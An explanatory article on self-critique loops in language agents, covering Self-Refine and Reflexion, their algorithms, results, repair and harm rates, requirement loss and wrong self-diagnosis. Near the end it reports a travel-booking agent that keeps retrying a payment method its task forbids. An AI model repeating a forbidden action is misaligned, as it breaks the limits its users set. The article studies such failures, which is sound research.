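# Verbal reflection and self-refinement in language agents: how self-critique improves an output and how it can damage the original task

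## What self-critique loops are and the terms used to describe them

In a self-critique loop, a language model produces an output, the same model or another one comments on what is wrong with it, and the first model revises the output using those comments. The loop can run once or many times. In a related procedure, the model writes down why an attempt failed and starts the task again using that note. Researchers loosely call these procedures self-refinement, self-correction or reflection. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found that "self-correction" covers everything from a model revising its own answer without help to systems that depend on search engines and code interpreters. Results that look contradictory often come from different procedures with the same name.

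### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It learns to do this in training, which adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its predictions. The prompt is the text someone gives the model to work from, such as instructions, documents or examples. The context window is everything the model can refer to while it writes, including its own reply so far. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares the window to a working memory. Its maximum size in flagship Claude models is up to a million tokens, which Anthropic estimates is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

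When a model revises a draft, the only details it has about the particular task are those in its context window. If the program running the loop leaves the original request out of the prompt, the model loses access to any details that appeared only there, such as a customer's name or a deadline.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps using tools such as a web search, a file editor or a program that runs code. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, uses the word only for systems in which the model directs the process and chooses its tools. It calls a system that follows a fixed path set in code a "workflow". Many loops in the research literature are workflows by that standard, since a short script calls the model to draft, then to criticise, then to rewrite. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses a broader definition, which counts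 a model inside a loop with tools and memory as an agent, but not a model called once. The choice of definition makes little difference to what follows.

### The parts of the loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which one model writes a draft, critiques it and rewrites it. The paper introduces the loop with an everyday example. Someone who needs data from a colleague types "Send me the data ASAP", notices on rereading that it sounds rude, and changes it to a polite request that greets Ashley by name and asks for the data "at your earliest convenience". The first message is the draft, the observation that it sounds rude is the critique, and the polite version is the rewrite, which becomes the draft for any further round. A round is one critique followed by one rewrite.

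A loop also needs an evaluator, which judges whether a draft is good enough. Chen and colleagues apply the term to any mechanism that turns an output into a signal of quality, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a human rater or another language model. They add that "better", in any claim of self-improvement, always means better according to some evaluator. In many loops, a single model call returns both comments and a score, so it acts as both critic and evaluator. The two roles are still worth distinguishing because a model can write a sensible comment and attach a misleading score to it.

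The stopping rule determines when the loop ends. The simplest rule is a fixed number of rounds. Other loops end when the evaluator accepts the output, usually with a limit on rounds or cost in case it never does. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a command that keeps it looping until it judges a stated goal complete or uses up its token budget, as Willison reported in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026). Memory is the text the loop carries from one round or attempt to the next. It may hold all the earlier drafts and critiques, or just a sentence or two about what went wrong.

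*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's agent platform, includes a complete run that shows all these parts. One agent had to write a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars in the United States, covering seven topics. A second agent, the grader, worked from a rubric, a written list of what to check and how. It opened every page the brief cited and searched for the quoted words. Five of the seven topics passed in the first draft. The passage on demand charges, a part of the charging stations' electricity costs, contained no figure. The brief also cited a news article for a charging company's net loss, but the rubric required a filing with the US securities regulator. The writer added the figure and cited a document from the regulator's website, but the grader rejected the document because it was a press release attached to a filing. The second rewrite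 passed, about thirteen minutes after the start. The grader supplied both the critique and the verdict, and the loop was capped at five iterations.

### Revising or retrying, alone or with help

In the email and the charging brief, the loop revises one draft. Each rewrite starts from the existing text, so it can keep what the draft got right, but it can also introduce errors there. When an agent fails a household task in a text-based game, the game resets, and the agent has to retry without the old attempt as a draft. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had the agent write a short account of its mistake, called a reflection, and placed it in the prompt for the next attempt. Retrying has a different risk, since the reflection can carry a wrong diagnosis into a new attempt.

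Asking a model the same question ten times and picking the most common answer is different from both. Kamoi and colleagues exclude that method from self-correction because it doesn't revise any answer. They treat it as a baseline that a loop should outperform, which is reasonable because both use extra computation.

Self-correction can be unaided or can draw on outside feedback. In unaided self-correction, which the literature calls "intrinsic", the model has only the task and its own draft. Outside feedback is information that the model did not produce by judging itself, such as a failed test, a search result, a checklist or a person's comment. *RefineBench* (2025) gave models up to five turns at the same tasks, with and without guidance from a checklist. The pass rate of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, went from 4.7% to 4.6% without guidance and to 69.7% with it. The checklist also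 defined success, so 69.7% is closer to a ceiling than to what an ordinary user's comments would achieve.

Whether feedback counts as outside feedback depends more on the source of its information than on the number of models involved. The grader of the charging brief ran on the same model as the writer, but its feedback was outside feedback because it drew on a rubric that two people had written and on web pages it fetched. If the platform had only asked a second copy of the model whether the brief looked good, the loop would have gained a fresh reading but no new facts.

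### From trained correctors to prompted loops

A developer can obtain critiques and rewrites by prompting, which changes only the text the model receives, or by training, which changes the model's weights so that it becomes better at revising. Much of the early work used training. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, observed that drafts often meet most of their requirements but miss a few, for example by omitting some required words. They paired a generator, which writes the draft, with a separate corrector. To train the corrector, they collected many outputs for the same prompt, scored them, and paired lower-scoring outputs with higher-scoring ones. Training favoured pairs with a large gain in score and pairs whose texts were similar, so the corrector learned to improve a draft while staying close to it. On two tasks, the share of required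 content that appeared in the output rose from 91.4% to 94.6% and from 91.5% to 98.8%, with no loss of fluency.

The idea is much older than language models. Madaan and colleagues trace it to studies of human writing and problem-solving from the 1960s to the 1980s, and by 2022 people had prompted models to revise harmful answers. Two prompting papers from March 2023, *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion*, established the loop in its present form because their methods needed no special training and anyone with access to a capable model could copy them.

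Such loops are now routine in coding and writing agents. GitHub's Copilot coding agent reviews and revises its own changes before asking a person to look. Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI had Codex review its own work, request reviews from other agents and revise until all the agent reviewers were satisfied. Human review was optional, and the product reached roughly a million lines of code in five months.

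### Required items and the goal of a task

Suppose the blunt email had read, "Send me the data for order 48213 by Thursday." A critic that checks only tone will flag the bluntness. A rewrite that asks Ashley to send the data whenever she has a moment fixes the tone, but Ashley no longer knows which data to send or when. The order number and the deadline are required items, features that an output must contain to do its job. Facts, keywords and file formats can also be required items. Requirement loss occurs when a rewrite removes, distorts or blurs a required item. The original example comes close to this because it replaces "ASAP", which conveys urgency, with "at your earliest convenience", which leaves the timing to Ashley.

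The goal of that email is to get the right data in time. Politeness, which came up in the critique, may well help, but a revision can make the draft more polite and less likely to achieve that goal. Some systems therefore record the difference between the goal and the qualities mentioned in a critique. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a system for generating brand content, each revision a user requests follows a contract that states what should stay the same and what may change.

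The charging brief contains a small instance of the same gap. The writing agent had standing instructions to write one-page briefs, but the grader's rubric, which listed seven topics and several citation checks, had no criterion for length. The first draft was 7,607 characters including its list of sources, or about two printed pages, and the first rewrite was 7,989. The grader approved the final version without mentioning length, as its rubric allowed. A loop improves what its critic checks, and the rewrite determines whether the rest is preserved. Nowicki and Bhat make the related point that a grader using only the seven-topic task description would have missed both of the faults that this grader caught.

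### When does another round help?

The question for any such loop is when another round brings the output closer to its goal and when it takes it further away. For tasks with right and wrong answers, two quantities settle it. The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong outputs that a round makes right. The harm rate, h, is the share of right outputs that a round makes wrong. If a share p of the drafts is right beforehand, the share that is right after one round is

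p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

and the round helps only if (1 − p)r is greater than ph. The better the drafts already are, the fewer errors remain to repair and the more correct work is exposed to harm.

The repair and harm rates of a real corrector can be calculated from results by Welleck and colleagues. Their small generator solved 8.57% of a set of grade-school math problems. Applying the corrector to every draft raised this to 21.26%. Applying it only to the wrong drafts, which requires knowing the answers in advance, gave 24.22%. The difference of about three points consists of right answers that the corrector broke. The repair rate, or share of wrong drafts fixed, is therefore about 17%, and the harm rate, or share of correct drafts broken, is about 35%. The score still more than doubled because so few drafts were correct to begin with. If the same rates held for a generator that was right more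 than a third of the time, the corrector would lower its score. They might not hold, since a stronger generator leaves different errors, but an average gain is still a poor measure of the risk to a draft that was already correct.

Many outputs are not simply right or wrong, so a round of self-critique can make them somewhat better or worse. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to read a film review and estimate the rating its author gave on a scale from 1 to 10, then to keep or change their estimate without any new information. The human participants' average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00. All five models in the main comparison got worse on the second pass, with the largest increase in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 1.59 to 2.06. These are older models, but the paper reports that tests with two models from the GPT-5 series confirmed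 the general pattern. Following research on human thinking, it separates error detection, which is noticing that something is wrong, from error correction, which is producing something better. A loop can fail at either, or at both while appearing to succeed. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a mistaken assumption may survive several rounds while the surface of the text improves.

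The last draft of a longer loop may not be the best one to keep. An engineer at Anthropic built a system in which one agent designed web pages and another opened them in a browser, scored them and wrote critiques, for 5 to 15 rounds per run. Scores generally rose and later pages tended to be better, but the engineer regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. A loop that returns its final draft by default, as the one in *Self-Refine* does, would have discarded those pages.

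## Self-Refine, a loop that critiques and rewrites one draft

Madaan and colleagues wrote three prompts for each task in the *Self-Refine* loop, one each for the first draft, the critique and the rewrite. Their results and the main objections to them are based on models available in 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to how much current models would gain.

### The algorithm

In the formulas below, M is the model, x is the task input and ‖ joins pieces of text end to end. The model first writes a draft, y₀, from the drafting prompt and the input:

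y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

The drafting prompt contains a few pairs of inputs and outputs for the model to imitate, a technique that researchers call few-shot prompting. Next, the model writes feedback on the current draft, yₜ, where t counts the rounds from zero:

fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)

The examples in this second prompt also include feedback. Madaan and colleagues wanted this feedback to be "specific", meaning it points to particular words in the draft, and "actionable", meaning it proposes a change.

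The program running the loop then applies the stop test. Depending on the task, the loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the feedback contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score. The general limit was four rounds, though the dialogue experiment used three and the code readability experiment five. If the loop continues, the model writes a new draft:

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

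This prompt includes every earlier draft and the feedback on it, so the model can avoid repeating mistakes. When the loop ends, the program returns the latest draft.

All three calls include the input, so the details of the request are always in the context window. But the critique call includes only the newest draft. If a rewrite deleted a useful fact that was in the first draft but not in the input, nothing in the next critique call would show that the fact had been there.

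One of the paper's examples is a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The first draft uses a loop, so it performs about a million additions when n is a million. The feedback is that the code is slow because it uses brute force, and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better. The rewrite returns that formula, which takes three operations for any n. Both versions give 10 when n is 4. The rewrite also renames the function from "sum" to "sum_faster", although the feedback was only about speed. The new name does no harm in an illustration, but in a larger program, any line that used the old name would no longer reach this function.

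### Results on seven tasks

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The tasks were replying in a conversation, rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment, inventing an acronym for a title, making code more readable, making code faster, solving grade-school maths problems, and "constrained generation" (writing a sentence that includes 20 to 30 given keywords). Each cell of the table gives the score without the loop, then the score with it.

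| Task | What the score measures | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Share of comparisons won | 36.4 / 63.6 | 40.1 / 59.9 | 25.4 / 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | Share of comparisons won | 8.8 / 30.4 | 11.4 / 43.2 | 3.8 / 36.2 |
| Acronyms | Share of comparisons won | 41.6 / 56.4 | 27.2 / 37.2 | 30.4 / 56.0 |
| Code readability | Share of variables with meaningful names | 37.4 / 51.3 | 27.7 / 63.1 | 27.4 / 56.2 |
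| Code speed | Share of programs made faster | 14.8 / 23.0 | 23.9 / 27.5 | 27.3 / 36.0 |
| Constrained generation | Keyword coverage | 28.0 / 37.0 | 44.0 / 67.0 | 15.0 / 45.0 |
| Mathematics | Share of problems solved | 64.1 / 64.1 | 74.8 / 75.0 | 92.9 / 93.1 |

On mathematics, the loop gained at most 0.2 points, or about three problems out of 1,319. The obstacle was the critique step. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it missed most of its errors. Madaan and colleagues also ran a version that used the correct answers to send only wrong drafts on for revision. The gains were then 4.8 points for GPT-3.5, 1.4 for ChatGPT and 0.7 for GPT-4. Those gains imply repair rates of only about 13%, 6% and 10%, and the harm rate was zero because correct drafts were not revised. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct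 Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that without the correct answers to guide revision, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became less accurate in most tests after reviewing their own reasoning.

### What the scores measure

GPT-4's two dialogue figures, 25.4 and 74.6, add up to 100 because they are shares of wins. A judge compared replies produced with and without the loop and chose the loop's reply about three times in four. Madaan and colleagues confirm in their appendix that they scored dialogue, sentiment reversal and acronyms this way, with ties making up any remainder. In sentiment reversal, GPT-4's shares of 3.8 and 36.2 leave 60% of the comparisons as ties. In the main text, they describe the dialogue gap as a 49.2-point improvement. Two equally good methods would each win half the comparisons, so the loop did 24.6 points better than an even split.

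This also affects the paper's headline figure, an average improvement of about 20 points in task performance. That average combines gaps between shares of wins with changes in a score. The gaps average about 26 points on the three tasks with head-to-head comparisons, and the score changes average about 13 points on the other four.

A language model judged the outputs for the table, but people also preferred the refined ones. Madaan and colleagues compared 150 pairs per task themselves, without knowing which method had produced which output. They chose the loop's output over the direct one by 75% to 21% in sentiment reversal, 48% to 20% in dialogue and 45% to 12% for acronyms. Independent judges would have been better, since Madaan and colleagues had designed the method and knew what it was supposed to improve. They also describe the refined dialogue replies as more elaborate, so they may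 have recognized some of them.

A preferred output may be no closer to the goal than the draft it replaced. According to an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier, GPT-3.5's direct rewrites already had the requested sentiment in every case when the target was positive, and in 92% of cases when it was negative. The loop raised the figure for negative targets only to 93.6%. It mainly made the language stronger, which the prompts encouraged. They include example feedback praising a review for being as negative as it can get, followed by a request to make it even more negative.

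In one run, GPT-4 had to reverse the sentiment of the review "The food was amazing, I loved it!!" The first rewrite called the food "atrocious". The feedback was that this was very negative but should be more so, and two rounds later the food was "absolutely revolting". The feedback on that version was that it still contained "amazing" and "loved it", which were in the original review but not in the draft.

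The readability scores have a different limitation, because the loop started from existing code written for programming competitions instead of drafting its own. The baseline therefore reflects the style of programmers who had little reason to choose clear names. In a sample of 60 programs, the loop's best setting gave 70% of variables meaningful names, compared with 65% when people rewrote the same code. Madaan and colleagues also counted comments and functions, but none of these measures tests whether the rewritten program still works.

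### Feedback and rounds

Madaan and colleagues tested whether the content of the feedback matters by comparing three versions of Self-Refine. The first used the usual specific feedback, such as advice to avoid repeated calculations inside a loop. The second used generic feedback, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code". In the third, the model rewrote its draft without feedback.

| Task and model | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
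|---|---|---|---|
| Code speed, ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Sentiment reversal, ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The order is the same on every task, but only the sentiment result is clear. The margin of error is about 3.5 points for the code score and about 8 for the acronym score, so the difference between specific and generic feedback on those tasks could be due to chance. Specific feedback plausibly helps most when the model wouldn't know what to change without it, as with a review that is already negative but not negative enough for the judge.

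The first round usually brought the largest gain. Averaged over the three models, the score for code speed rose from 22.0 to 27.0, 27.9 and 28.8 over three rounds, so about three-quarters of the improvement came in the first round. Constrained generation rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7. Sentiment reversal rose more evenly, from 33.9 to 34.9, 36.1 and 36.8. These sentiment figures must come from a different measure than the main results, where the scores without the loop average 8.0.

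Madaan and colleagues also checked whether the loop helped only because it made more attempts. They had ChatGPT write four independent outputs and compared all four with the refined one. Human judges still preferred the refined output.

When the loop failed, poor feedback was usually the cause. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures on code speed and mathematics tasks. The feedback proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. The model misapplied good feedback in only 6%. Rewriting was less reliable in dialogue, where the rewrite ignored the feedback in 25% of sampled replies and introduced a new problem in 20%.

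Vicuna-13B, a small and weaker open model, could not run the loop. It wrote reasonable first drafts but often failed to produce feedback in the required format, and its rewrites tended to repeat the old draft or drift into an invented conversation. When ChatGPT critiqued and rewrote Vicuna's maths drafts, the share of correct answers rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the problems when it started from scratch, so the weak drafts appear to have lowered its accuracy.

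### Choosing among the drafts

Later drafts were not always better. Madaan and colleagues warn that when a task has several criteria, a rewrite can improve on one and get worse on another. Their feedback prompt for acronyms gives up to five points each for ease of pronunciation, ease of spelling, relation to the title, positive connotation and familiarity. In one run, four successive acronyms scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. They propose scoring every draft on each quality and returning the one with the highest total. They write in the appendix that the main algorithm does this, but the printed algorithm returns the last draft.

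The rule for choosing which draft to return can decide the result. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, reran several of the tasks and showed one run that generated acronyms for the title "Atmospheric Aerosols and Optics Data Library". The model proposed AAODL, AEROPTIC, AEROLIB, AEROPTDATA and AEROPTLIB, in that order, and scored them 15, 14, 17, 14 and 12. Choosing the highest score gives AEROLIB, while choosing the last draft gives AEROPTLIB, the lowest-scoring of the five. In their dialogue experiment, Madaan and colleagues selected by score but excluded the first draft, so the loop had to return a rewrite even if every rewrite scored lower than the original reply.

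Selecting by total score also has a weakness, because points for one quality can make up for the loss of another. The scores themselves can also be wrong. Both problems appear in an example that Madaan and colleagues put in the acronym rewriting prompt for the model to imitate. The example starts with the title "Computer Science Conference and Education" and the acronym CSCE, which scores 20, and improves it to CSCLE, for "Computer Science Conference and Learning Experience", which scores 23. The rewrite changes the title, the one thing the task had fixed, yet CSCLE still receives full marks for its relation to the title. The higher total comes entirely from familiarity, which rises from 2 points to 5 even though the accompanying comment says that CSCLE is not well known. A model could learn from this example to alter the title as a way to improve an acronym.

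### Requirements missing from the first prompt

A loop can also look effective because its first drafts are worse than they need to be. Huang and colleagues made this objection about constrained generation. The drafting prompt contained the keywords and example sentences, but no instruction to use every keyword. The feedback prompt conveyed that requirement through a question about which keywords were missing. An improvement might therefore come from giving the model the missing requirement.

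They tested the idea with a version of ChatGPT. With the original prompts, the loop raised keyword coverage from 53.0 to 61.1, a smaller gain than the original rise from 44.0 to 67.0. They then added one instruction to the drafting prompt: "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts". Coverage reached 81.8 with one call to the model, whereas the loop needed seven calls to reach 61.1. When they ran the loop on these better drafts, coverage fell to 75.1.

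That fall is a measured case of requirement loss. The rewrites lost more of the required keywords than they added, even though the model was told to check specifically for missing keywords when giving feedback. Some of the loss may have come from squeezing a paragraph into a shorter form. The model was now told to write a paragraph, which has more room for keywords than a sentence, but the rewriting prompt still told it to improve a "sentence". Either way, the practical advice is to state every requirement in the first prompt before crediting a loop with meeting it.

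Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems in two of the tasks with the most impressive gains. The drafting prompt for dialogue listed the desired traits of a reply, including "not interesting" and "not very engaging". The feedback prompt then had the model mark replies down for being dull. In sentiment reversal, the drafting examples included small changes, such as turning a very positive review into a positive one, while the rewriting examples made reviews very negative. Both mismatches made the first drafts worse, so the published gains overstate what the loop would add to a well-prompted draft.

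Kamoi and colleagues count constrained generation among the tasks where a self-critique loop can work, because checking whether a required word appears in a text is easy. A language model can still get the check wrong, and a few lines of ordinary code would be more reliable. In a run that Jiang and colleagues printed, the draft began with a motorcycle owner walking through a club, but the feedback listed "owner" and "club" as missing. After two rewrites, the feedback listed 20 missing keywords, 16 of which were in the text in some form.

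Jiang and colleagues argue that the loop raises scores on this task mostly by making sentences longer. In their own example, though, the added text also brought in several of the keywords. They also had models choose between earlier and later drafts on five of the tasks. The models chose the later draft between 46.5% and 58.7% of the time, depending on the task, which is close to chance. This suggests that a model is a weak judge of whether its own rewrite was an improvement, but it does not refute the human preferences reported by Madaan and colleagues.

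Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction may work for style and safety, because a model can often recognise an inappropriate reply even when it cannot find an error in its reasoning. Newer models have also had mixed results on puzzles and mathematics. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) found that one round of Self-Refine raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 34% to 36% but lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning, from 69% to 61%.

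## Reflexion, or written lessons carried to the next attempt

*Reflexion* usually has the agent restart the task with its reflections in the prompt, whereas Self-Refine edits a draft. Shinn and colleagues tested the method on household tasks, factual questions and programming. Their results depend heavily on the evaluator, which in one experiment had access to the correct answers.

### How the loop works

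The actor is the language model that attempts the task. It receives the task, any stored reflections and its observations from the current attempt, and it produces actions or an answer. In the household experiments it used a format called ReAct, in which a model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. The trajectory, τ, is the full record of an attempt.

The evaluator takes the trajectory and returns a score, r, which is often only "success" or "failure". After a failure, the self-reflection model, a language model with its own prompt, receives the trajectory, the score and the existing memory. It writes a reflection, s, that explains the failure and proposes a change. For attempt t:

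τₜ = actor(task, mem)

rₜ = evaluator(τₜ)

sₜ = reflector(τₜ, rₜ, mem)

The program then adds sₜ to the memory (mem), resets the environment and starts the next attempt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The memory usually holds only the last one to three reflections, because the models of 2023 had small context windows. Each reflection is only a few sentences, so it leaves out some of the detail in a long trajectory.

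In programming tasks, the actor also receives its previous code and the test results, so it edits a draft, as Self-Refine does.

Shinn and colleagues call the method verbal reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts a model's weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. *Reflexion* changes only the text in memory, not the weights. Shinn and colleagues compare a reflection to a gradient, which is used to work out which way to move each weight. The comparison is loose because a gradient is derived mathematically from the score, while a reflection is a model's interpretation of what happened. They acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success.

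### The mug and the desk lamp

In one of the paper's examples, a reflection helps even though its diagnosis is wrong. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. After searching the drawers, it reached desk 1, which held both a mug and a lamp. It picked up the mug and then planned a search for a lamp, although it had just seen one. It went to desk 2, which had no lamp, wrote that it had found one there, and tried twice to use it. The game returned "Nothing happens" both times, and the attempt failed.

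In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp, which completed the task.

Shinn and colleagues present the order of the search as the lesson. But the successful attempt also took the mug first, so the order cannot have been the problem. The agent's real mistakes were to walk away from the lamp and then hallucinate another one, and neither appears in the reflection. The reflection helped because, along with the wrong diagnosis, it happened to record where the lamp was.

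### Results and what the evaluator knew

The table gives the main results. The programming scores are the share of problems for which the submitted program passed hidden tests.

| Task | What triggered another attempt | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks | Hand-written rule | About 75% | 97% |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions, GPT-4 with search | Comparison with the right answer | 39% | 51% |
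| HumanEval, Python | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | Tests the model wrote | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | Tests the model wrote | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems in Python | Tests the model wrote | 7.5% | 15.0% |

ALFWorld is a text-based game that signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has become hopeless. Shinn and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as failed if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions. With reflections, the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks (97%) within 12 further attempts. The comparison agent stopped improving after six or seven attempts. It was a fair baseline because it had the same rule and resets but wrote no reflections. Both agents still relied on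 outside feedback, since the rule came from people who knew what being stuck looks like in this game, and the game confirmed each success. The 97% also counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, so it does not measure how reliable a single attempt is.

HotPotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. After each attempt, a program compared the agent's answer with the correct one, and the agent tried again only if they differed. The agent therefore never revised a correct answer, so the harm rate was zero by design. Someone using the agent to find an unknown answer could not run this check. The experiment does show that the written explanation helps, because with the relevant articles supplied, reflections raised accuracy by 8 points more than simply showing the actor its previous attempt.

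An exact comparison can also mislead the agent. *MAR* (Ozer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a run in which the agent had to name a brewery in Escondido, California. It answered "Stone Brewing Co.", but the program marked this wrong because the answer key had "Stone Brewing". The agent reflected on this supposed mistake, kept searching for a different answer, and ran out of time on the fifth attempt without one.

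Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested reflection without an answer key by having small open models solve maths problems and judge their own answers. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged every answer correct, so it never reflected or retried. Mirzaei then forced the models to reflect and retry three times. Even with a 7-billion-parameter model, this did significantly worse than using the same number of tokens to generate independent answers and choosing the most common one. Larger models may judge themselves better, but a loop that relies on the model's own judgment to trigger retries can stop working without any visible sign.

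For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and ran its code against them. If a test failed, it wrote a reflection and revised the code. The model had no access to HumanEval's hidden tests, yet its score rose from 80% to 91%. Ozer and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and got a similar gain, from 81.7% to 89.4%.

### Where reflection failed

On MBPP, another set of short programming problems, the Python score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to wrong programs passing the model's own tests, which makes the loop stop and submit them. Of the programs that passed these tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

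That can explain why Reflexion gained little on MBPP, but not why it did worse than the baseline, which would have submitted the same wrong program. Unless the difference is chance, the loop must also have broken correct programs. The paper's other figures suggest that false alarms from the model's tests caused this. MBPP programs that failed those tests were correct 59% of the time, compared with 40% on HumanEval. Each false alarm prompted the model to explain a bug that did not exist and to edit working code. Shinn and colleagues considered false alarms the less serious error because the agent might realise that the test was wrong and keep its code.

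Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the loop on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 68% with both tests and reflections, but still 60% with tests alone, so in this experiment test results helped only when the model first explained them in words. With reflections but no tests, it solved 52%. They attribute this drop to the agent being unable to tell whether its code was already correct, so it had to go through every round and made harmful edits along the way. The explanation is plausible, but a difference of 8 points is only four problems.

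A weak model gained nothing from the method. StarChat-beta, a small open model, solved 26% of the HumanEval problems with or without it.

The method also failed on WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues ran 100 requests and stopped after four attempts because they saw no sign of improvement. They concluded that the task requires more varied exploration than the reflections encouraged. Finding a product may take a very different search query, and the reflections did little to help the agent think of one.

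### Reflection compared with simply trying again

Newer models have changed the WebShop result, but not always for the better. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to six attempts at each of 100 requests, either with reflections or with no memory of earlier failures. Both versions shared the same first attempt. Reflections raised the share of requests completed from 39% to 55% with GPT-5.4 nano and from 45% to 51% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but lowered it from 50% to 46% with GLM-4.7-FlashX. The margin of error is roughly eight points, so only the GPT-5.4 nano difference is clearly larger than chance would produce.

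They also returned to two of the original tasks, using GPT-4o mini. On HotPotQA, an agent that retried without memory improved from 36% to 50% over five attempts, while the agent with reflections reached 49%. Shinn and colleagues had reported that retrying without reflection never corrected an answer that was wrong on the first attempt. In the new experiment it corrected 14, so part of the original gain from reflection may have come from comparing it with a baseline that did not vary its answers enough.

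On ALFWorld, the agent solved 76.1% of tasks with reflections and 74.6% without them. It solved 15 tasks only with reflections and 13 only without them, so the results differed more than the totals suggest. Hiding the reflections at random before a quarter of the retries gave the highest score, 81.3%. A reflection can keep an agent from repeating a mistake, but it can also commit every later attempt to the same explanation of what went wrong. An agent that retries without it may find a different solution.

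### Guessing which step caused the failure

Reinforcement learning researchers call the difficulty in the lamp example credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many steps deserve credit or blame for an outcome. If an agent takes 30 actions and then receives only the word "failure", there are many possible explanations. The self-reflection model generates one, and the agent treats it as established in the next attempt.

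A HotPotQA example in the *Reflexion* paper has this problem. The question was about an actor who appeared in both the film *Grown-Ups* and the comedy series *'Allo 'Allo!*. The agent chose Gorden Kaye, who was in the series but not the film. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it had searched for the wrong title and should have looked up Gorden Kaye. It had already looked him up, and that had led to the wrong answer. In the successful attempt, it looked up a different actor, Sam Kelly.

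Models from 2026 still often blame the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models records of failed tasks and asked for the earliest step that caused the failure. Two versions of GPT-5.6 and three recent Claude models found it in 43% to 52% of short records, which averaged nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of longer records, which averaged 29. None of the models was close to reliable, but their ranking means little because, judging by the percentages, the test included only 28 long records.

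Finding the right step is not enough either. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) annotates 1,821 recorded attempts with where and why they failed. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, an open model, correctly detected whether something had gone wrong about 94% of the time, but they detected, located and explained the failure correctly in fewer than 30% of cases. For mistakes made at a single step, agents later avoided a similar mistake 48.5% of the time when the model had got all three right, and 37.3% of the time otherwise. The published figures also imply a rate of only about 21% when the model found the right step but gave the wrong reason. These correlations fit the idea that a confident wrong explanation of the right step can be worse than a vague one, though some failures may be harder both to explain and to avoid.

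If an agent stores a wrong explanation for a failure, it can repeat the mistake. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives the example of a travel-booking agent whose task forbids paying for a change with travel certificates. The agent tries to pay with one, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again, still including the forbidden payment.

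In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for such cases in the public records of *Reflexion* runs. In 16 ALFWorld environments, at least half of the reflections after the first were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections named the task's object. For example, one task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections discussed a tomato and a microwave. A count of zero is so extreme that a mismatch between the records and the task list might also explain it, and the paper does not rule this out.

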